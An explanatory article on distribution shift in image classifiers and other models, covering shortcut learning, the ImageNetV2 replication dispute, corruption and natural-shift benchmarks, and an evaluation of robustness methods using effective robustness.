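# Robustness to distribution shift and the limits of training-time methods

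## What is distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital's scanner might produce slightly different X-ray images from the scanners that supplied the training data, or a wildlife survey might move its cameras to another valley. The model's accuracy usually falls in such cases, often with no sign of trouble in the developers' earlier tests. Researchers have proposed many changes to training to prevent this, and several large comparisons have since tested whether they work.

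### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label $y$ (say, "cow") to an input $x$ (say, a photograph). A developer collects labelled examples and splits them at random into a training set and a test set. The developer uses the training set to fit the model's parameters $\theta$, the internal numbers that determine its answers, and keeps the test set aside until the end. The model's standard accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly. Accuracy under shift is the same measurement on test data from a different source.

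Standard accuracy is a sound forecast of later performance only if the training, test and future examples are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution $p(x,y)$, which gives the chance of each combination of input and label. This condition is called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A random split ensures that the training and test sets meet it, but does nothing for the future examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both sets would have similar mixes of writers. The shuffling removed the record of what changes from one writer to the next, which a developer would want to know before running the model on digits from a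 new writer.

Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average error on the training set. Its usual name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer for $x_i$ gets further from the correct label $y_i$. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, whatever its source. If the data come from five hospitals, ordinary training pools them and minimises the average loss over all the examples.

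Much of the evidence on shift comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Developers often start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset. They can then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples for the task. People also use some pretrained models without fine-tuning.

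### Three kinds of shift

The distribution $p(x,y)$ factors in two ways, as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x|y)$, where the bar means "given". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation of label to input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. Suppose a phone app is trained to identify trees from summer photographs, and its users keep taking pictures through the winter. The correct label for a photo of a birch is still "birch", but many photos now show bare branches, which were rare in the training data.

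In label shift, the frequencies of the labels $p(y)$ change while each label's typical inputs $p(x|y)$ stay the same. For example, flu looks the same in January as in June, but more patients have it. This matters even for a model that has learned $p(x|y)$ exactly. Suppose fever with a cough occurs in 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients, and that 5% of patients have flu in June and 30% in January. The probability that a patient with those symptoms has flu is then about 30% in June and 77% in January, so a model tuned to June's flu rate will miss many cases in January.

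Concept shift is a change in $p(y|x)$, so the same input has a different correct answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A language model trained before 2023 may still be more likely to answer Paris Saint-Germain than Inter Miami.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and its own standards for diagnosis.

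### Natural and synthetic shift

A second distinction concerns where the shifted test data come from. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Its synthetic shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, heavy compression, and tiny perturbations computed to cause errors. Its natural shifts include ImageNetV2, which was made by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

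Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and precisely defined. The experimenter knows what changed, can increase it in steps, and can usually be confident that the correct label still applies. For this reason, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treats corrupted photographs as a form of covariate shift and uses them to study calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But deployed models mostly encounter natural shifts, which nobody can specify precisely. Only experiments can show whether robustness to added noise carries over to a new camera in a new place. Such experiments need a measure like effective robustness, which counts only accuracy under shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts.

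Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide an unusually clean example of natural distribution shift. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) took images from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. The region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so mainly the scenery and lighting changed. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. *WildIng* (2026) uses a much larger shift, between camera traps in the African savanna and the southwestern United States.

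### Spurious cues and shortcut learning

Scenery can affect how a program classifies animals. Beery and colleagues ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

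*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks share this form. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

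In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the original layout can't show which of these rules the network learned.

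Ordinary photographs contain usable shortcuts too. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. In a second test, giving each object a background from a random class, instead of one from its own class, lowered the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models by 6 to 14 percentage points. These models therefore use the background as well as the object.

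### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using only two cues. The animal's shape points to the correct label 85% of the time in both training and use. The background (pasture or desert) points to the correct label 95% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time in use, where it carries no information. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that among cows, for example, the background is equally likely to mislead whether or not the shape does. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of images with each combination of correct and misleading cues.

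| Background | Shape | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| right | wrong | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| wrong | right | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% |

When the cues disagree in training, the background is right about 77% of the time (in 14.25% of all training examples, against 4.25% for the shape). The best possible rule on the training data therefore always follows the background. That rule is 95% accurate in training and 50% accurate in use, while a rule that uses only the shape is 85% accurate in both.

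Ordinary training will choose the first rule because the shape-only rule makes three times as many errors on the training data. Neither a thousand times more images from the same source nor a held-out test set would change this ranking, because 95% of the images would still have helpful backgrounds. Average error depends on the mix of cases, and the two rules disagree on 18.5% of cases in the training distribution but on half of the images in use.

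The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on what we count as the input. If $x$ is just the two cues, then a camel-like shape on grass has a 77% probability of being a cow in training and 15% in use, which is concept shift. If $x$ is the full photograph, and a careful observer could always name the animal from it, then $p(y|x)$ is the same in training and in use, and the shift is covariate.

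Two experiments resemble this set-up but use real networks. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built, the shape of a digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain (a domain is one identifiable source of data), 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training domains but 17.1% accurate on the test domain, where random guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network scored 73% on the test domain when it was trained on greyscale copies, so that it could use only shape.

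Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut out of photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. They fine-tuned a pretrained network by ordinary training until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the training mix, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%, even though it had classified every training image of that combination correctly. A network that relied on the background alone, as in the toy calculation, would have scored zero on the mismatched images, so this one had evidently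 learned something about birds.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Choosing the shape over the background would have required knowing in advance which cue was going to fail. If the cameras had instead moved to a place where the animals are distant and the light is poor, the shape rule's accuracy might have dropped to 50% while the background rule's stayed at 95%. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which rule will do better after the move.

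The same argument applies to any training method, since each takes in data and returns one classifier. Suppose two possible futures both fit the training data perfectly but give opposite labels to some kind of input absent from those data. The method returns the same classifier for both, so the classifier must mislabel that kind of input in at least one of them. As Geirhos and colleagues write, "data cannot replace making assumptions". Some assumptions are built into the architecture. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

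Sagawa and colleagues state the assumption in the training objective itself. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L(\theta, Q)$$

Here $L(\theta, Q)$ is the model's expected loss on data drawn from $Q$. Choosing $\mathcal{Q}$ involves a tradeoff, because a very broad set leads to overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible distributions, while a narrow one leaves the model vulnerable to distributions outside it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows an example of the second problem. When the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds changed moderately, most of the existing methods in its comparison lost a notable amount of accuracy on their worst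 group.

The main families of robustness methods differ largely in what they assume:

- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated or blurred images, on the assumption that the alterations leave the label unchanged and resemble the shifts to come.
- Adversarial training adds inputs with small perturbations computed to make the model err, which targets shifts that are small changes to each input.
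- Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst-off group of training examples, and its developer has to name the groups beforehand.
- Invariant learning searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain, which works only if, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) spells out, the spurious cues vary between those domains while the real relationship does not.
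- Feature alignment trains the network so that its internal features follow the same distribution in every domain, and so assumes that the useful features do not themselves change in frequency.
- Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes.
- Training on larger and more varied data tries to bring the future inputs inside the training distribution, so that less of the shift is left to guess at.

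## How far does accuracy fall when the data change?

A second test set, collected the same way as the first, is about the mildest shift a researcher can arrange. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning models against the original test sets for almost a decade, so the published scores might have been higher than the same models would get on new images.

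### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the original, using the same keywords. Two graduate students labelled them, in place of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the original period. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them instructions close to the original ones. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched the mix in the original test set. These 10,000 images form ImageNetV2.

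Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results, with each model's rank among all those tested.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
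| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The 3-point fall at the top of the table looks small, but that model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Chance can't explain falls of this size on ImageNet, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point either way. The results also count against overfitting to the old test set, which was the more popular suspicion. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came out of the most rounds of tuning, but they fell slightly less than the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.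 Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images must differ from the old in some way that affects the models' accuracy, though they couldn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

### The dispute over ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other used the ten most-selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs of the same 1,000 classes, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest.

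The size of the fall depends heavily on how well the selection frequencies match, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each image, so each measured frequency was a noisy estimate. They compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads, and the coins in a second pile are fair. If you flip each coin ten times and keep the few fair coins that came up heads every time, their results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins. Most are poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's pictures, so a candidate with a high measured frequency often got it by chance.

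Engstrom and colleagues worked out the effect for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies $s$ follow beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The parameters are $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for Flickr. With $n$ workers per image, the frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture of the two:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

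If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and there are ten workers, the unfiltered Flickr distribution has a weight of 4/14, or 29%. This weight shrinks as the number of workers, $n$, grows, but never reaches zero.

They then measured the real images again, with 40 workers each. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first study. Reweighting the new images to match the original selection frequencies cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 workers leave some noise, they also modeled that noise statistically, which lowered the estimate to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Repeating the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the fall from 12 points to 14, which also supports the explanation.

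I think this settles that most of the original figure came from selection.

 

The models' mistakes remain after the correction, though. The correction attributes them to pictures that crowd workers recognised less readily, and a mistake on such a picture is a failure of the model only if a competent person could still name what it shows.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this on people. Many ImageNet photographs have several correct answers, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug on it, but only one official label. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images, and marked each as right or wrong. Five of the researchers then trained for the task and labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together.

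Each person's accuracy differed by at most one point between the original and new images. The models lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, even with every valid label counted. One network, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5% on the original images and 89.6% on the new ones. It beat two of the five people on the original images but none on the new ones. The human sample is small and consists entirely of the study's authors. Three of them had seen the images during the earlier review, though they then avoided the data for six months. These limitations still seem unlikely to hide a 5-point fall in all five people.

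*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original fall to ImageNetV2 having more images with several valid labels. This fits the results of Shankar and colleagues, who still found a fall in accuracy, but a smaller one. The corrections for selection and for multiple labels address different faults, so one should not be subtracted from the other. A reasonable reading is that the headline figure of 11 to 14 points was too high, but that a real fall of several points remains on images that careful people find no harder.

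### Corrupted photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) avoided the matching problem by altering existing test photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well models handle types of damage that were absent from their training data.

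Some corruptions hide an object much more than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on corruption $c$, summed over the severities $s$, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. People sometimes misread it as an error rate, but it is measured relative to AlexNet's errors. ResNet-50, a standard later network, has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet mislabels roughly 79% of the corrupted images, so ResNet-50 gets only about 40% of them right, compared with 76% of the clean ones. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell by 45%, but the mCE fell by only 23%.

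Each corrupted image has a clean version, so experimenters can compare a model's answers on the two. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that a fall in accuracy is the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A fall from 80% to 75% could mean that 5% of the answers became wrong and none became right, or that 15% became wrong and 10% became right. The model in the second case is much less stable, though its accuracy is the same.

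Wei and colleagues also tested whether synthetic corruption of ImageNet images could predict which ones classifiers would get wrong after other researchers had photographed them again from screens and prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images by the probability the model gave the correct label under synthetic corruption. The lowest 20% contained 67% of the failures in the milder screen photographs and 45% in the milder print photographs. When they ranked images by the model's confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruption therefore gives some useful information about which images are likely to fail when photographed again.

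### Household objects, hospitals and new cameras

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) takes nearly the opposite approach to ImageNetV2 by deliberately breaking the usual patterns in how objects are photographed. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app told each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, all chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

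On those shared classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

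Part of the gap comes from how the pictures are framed. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cropped the photographs to the object alone, and its models' accuracy rose by around 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. The models still did much worse than on ImageNet.

Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet images per class, and its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 50%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, training on these images should have raised accuracy more, so ObjectNet is probably a harder test as well as a shifted one. However, retraining more of the network might have helped more.

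Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the model must decide whether each shows a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another. A network trained in the standard way was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on patches from the test hospital. Guessing would score 50%.

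The iWildCam dataset in WILDS contains camera-trap photos of 182 species, with separate cameras for training and testing. Its main metric, macro F1, combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at the training cameras to 31.0 at new ones, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Most of the decline was evidently in the rarer species, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed much of it.

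### Vision-language models

These figures describe models that are now old. The strongest current models score so close to the maximum on many standard benchmarks that the tests barely separate them. Such scores are good evidence that the models can handle data like the benchmark's, but weak evidence about different data, because a model with a high standard score may lose either a little or a lot of accuracy when the data change. Measuring that loss requires testing the model on the shifted data, where a near-perfect score would show that it handles that shift.

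It is also hard to say what counts as shifted for models trained on much of the public internet, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) address this problem for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They look for objects that training probably covered thinly, either because the objects are incidental to the main scene or because they are familiar objects in an unusual form. They use several models to score how well a picture matches a description, collect the cases where an object that is present scores unexpectedly poorly, and have people check the results.

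The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. About 18,000 are "hard" cases, which the models used to select items agreed on, and 22,000 are "simple" cases, which they disagreed on. Further questions test counting and reasoning about the same objects. Lin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models and found that they performed notably worse than on ordinary images, even for common object categories.

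This result needs careful interpretation because selecting images that models often misclassify lowers accuracy whether or not the images are unfamiliar, and can also pick out mislabeled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this on ImageNetV2 by selecting images that one group of models got wrong and testing 36 other models on them. Those models were 72% accurate on the full set and 23% accurate on the selected images. They were 45% accurate on the selected images whose labels held up when checked, so much of the apparent difficulty came from bad labels.

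OODBench's human check should remove some such errors. Lin and colleagues also compared their images with the training data of open models and found negligible overlap in meaning, which supports calling the images shifted for those models. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison for closed models, so it is safer to treat OODBench as a test of difficult images than as a measure of shift alone.

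### Robot control

Comparisons are cleaner in robotics, because an experimenter can change one thing about a task that a robot already performs well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It has 22 changes that are in place before the robot starts, such as a different camera position or a reworded instruction, and 20 that happen partway through, such as an object moving or a camera failing. The researchers reviewed every changed task six times to confirm that it was still possible.

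Robot policies are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Seventeen policies were tested on eight tasks, and the table shows the success rates of five of those policies.

| Policy | Standard tasks | Changed before the start | Changed partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
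| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17, success fell by an average of 32 points for changes made beforehand and 26.5 for changes made partway through. Rankings also changed more than on ImageNetV2. FastWAM was second on the standard tasks but tied for tenth with changes made beforehand, largely because it succeeded only 5% of the time with altered camera images.

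Some of these changes make the task harder for any robot. It must take a longer path around an obstacle and make a new plan when an object moves. A changed camera angle is closer to a pure distribution shift, because the required movements stay the same.

Rewording the instructions had little effect on success rates. π0.5 succeeded 93.3% of the time with either wording, and OpenVLA-OFT, another policy, fell from 97.1% to 94.6%. These results may not show robustness to language, because a policy that ignores its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording. When the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, high-scoring models kept making nearly the same movements. The researchers caution that such examples don't prove that the models had memorised the tasks.

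### Satellite images

Earth observation models face shifts whenever someone applies them to another region, year or satellite. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) paired datasets that differ in these ways. They tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, on 11 tasks and five types of shift. According to the paper's abstract, the models did 15–20% worse on average on the shifted data, regardless of architecture, size or training method. General vision models and models trained only on the task at hand were about as robust as the geospatial models, so specialised pretraining brought no clear advantage.

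The cause of the fall is harder to identify. *RSPDBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind usually vary several factors at once, so a failure in a new country might come from the crops, the season or the sensor. The new dataset may also be more difficult, with smaller fields or blurrier pictures. One way to check is to train a comparable model on data from the new place. If that model does well there, the first model failed because the data were unfamiliar. If it also does badly, at least part of the fall is due to the new dataset being more difficult.

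## Do robustness methods help on naturally shifted images?

By 2020 researchers had published many robustness methods for ImageNet classifiers, but had tested most of them on altered images, such as the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over to unmodified photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Seventy-eight of the models were standard ones, trained on the usual 1,000-class dataset without targeting robustness. Most of the others either used a robustness method (86 models) or were trained on much more data (30 models).

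The robustness methods gave little or no benefit on most of the natural shifts. Other researchers have argued that the exceptions matter more than the main result suggests.

### How the methods work

Adversarial training changes the objective of ordinary training by adding a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(\theta; (x_i + \delta, y_i))$$

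For each training image $x_i$, the program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, within a size limit $\varepsilon$. It can't try every perturbation, so it repeatedly calculates which slight change to each pixel would increase the loss, makes that change, and trims the total back to the limit if necessary. Then it updates the model's parameters using the perturbed image.

The limit comes in several forms. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, with a typical value of 4/255 of the brightness range. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely move. In both cases the model has to keep its answer constant in a small region around each photograph, which lowers standard accuracy. One ResNet-50 trained with the 4/255 limit scored 62% on ImageNet, compared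 with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Data augmentation also trains the model on altered images, but usually without targeting its weak points. One version uses a style-transfer network to repaint photographs in the style of artworks. This keeps a cat's outline but replaces its fur with brushstrokes, so the model can't rely on texture. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of tones, and blends the results with the original.

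*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more elaborate method called DeepAugment. It passes each photograph through a network built for another purpose, such as compressing or sharpening images, and randomly damages that network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, with distortions that nobody designed by hand. The classifier then trains on the clean and distorted images together.

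Other methods change the architecture. Convolutional networks shrink their internal images in stages by keeping only some positions, so moving an object by a pixel or two can change the network's prediction. Some models in the study blur these internal images slightly before each shrinking step, which makes the prediction depend less on the object's exact position.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

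Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy under shift reflects both how well a model copes with the shift and how good a classifier it is in general.

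Their solution is to compare each model with what its standard accuracy predicts. If $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the standard accuracy of model $f$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under shift, effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy under shift that a standard model with the same standard accuracy would typically have. To find it, they plotted the standard models' two accuracies against each other and fitted a line. The fit works best if both accuracies are first put on a logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This scale stretches the ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, write the resulting curve as

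$$\beta(x) = \sigma(w \, \text{logit}(x) + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to an ordinary accuracy.

A rough baseline can be fitted from only two models. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, the repeat of ImageNet's test set, and ResNet-152's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. A line through these points on the logit scale has a slope of about 0.93 and an intercept of about −0.48. For NASNet-A, which has a standard accuracy of 82.5%, the line predicts 72.2% on ImageNetV2. This matches its actual score, so its effective robustness by this baseline is zero. If the 80% and 90% models faced the same shift, the line would predict 69.1% and 82.6%, so their effective robustness would be about +6 and −7 points.

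Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a method can raise it by making the model worse. One ResNet-50 trained against large perturbations was 1.35 points above the line on ImageNetV2, but its standard accuracy was only 48%. An ordinary ResNet-50 is far more accurate on both test sets, so nobody would choose the adversarially trained one for this task. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness,

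$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

where $f'$ is the model with the method and $f$ is the same model without it. A useful method should make both numbers positive. Relative robustness isn't enough by itself either, because anything that improves a classifier in general, such as a longer training run, can raise it.

### New collections of photographs

Four of the natural shifts used photographs collected differently from ImageNet's: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two sets of videos, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy under shift very well. The share of variation explained by the line, $r^2$, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust fit is probably looser because the YTBB categories match ImageNet's poorly.

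The table shows some of the results for ImageNetV2.

| Model | Change to the training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | +0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.53 |
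| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million extra images (JFT-300M) | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |

Differences of less than a point mean little here, because standard models fell up to about a point above or below the line, and two ordinary ResNet-50s in the study differed by 1.1 points. DeepAugment's +0.73 is within that range, and adding AugMix brought it back to about zero.

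Extra training data produced the clearest gains, but they were small for the amount of data used. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its standard accuracy. Extra data also didn't help reliably. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal image collection, used about 300 times as much data as a standard model, but its effective robustness was no higher.

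Some augmentations did better on the YTBB-Robust frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images added 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness. Training with Gaussian noise added 3.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. The frames come from YouTube, so video compression may explain the gain from JPEG training, though the study did not establish a cause. The same methods did not help consistently on the other datasets.

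### Neighbouring video frames

The two video datasets also allow a test of consistency. An experimenter checks the model's answers on one frame and on up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. The model passes only if it gets all of them right. Adversarial training tries to solve a similar problem, since in both cases a small change to the pixels should not change the answer.

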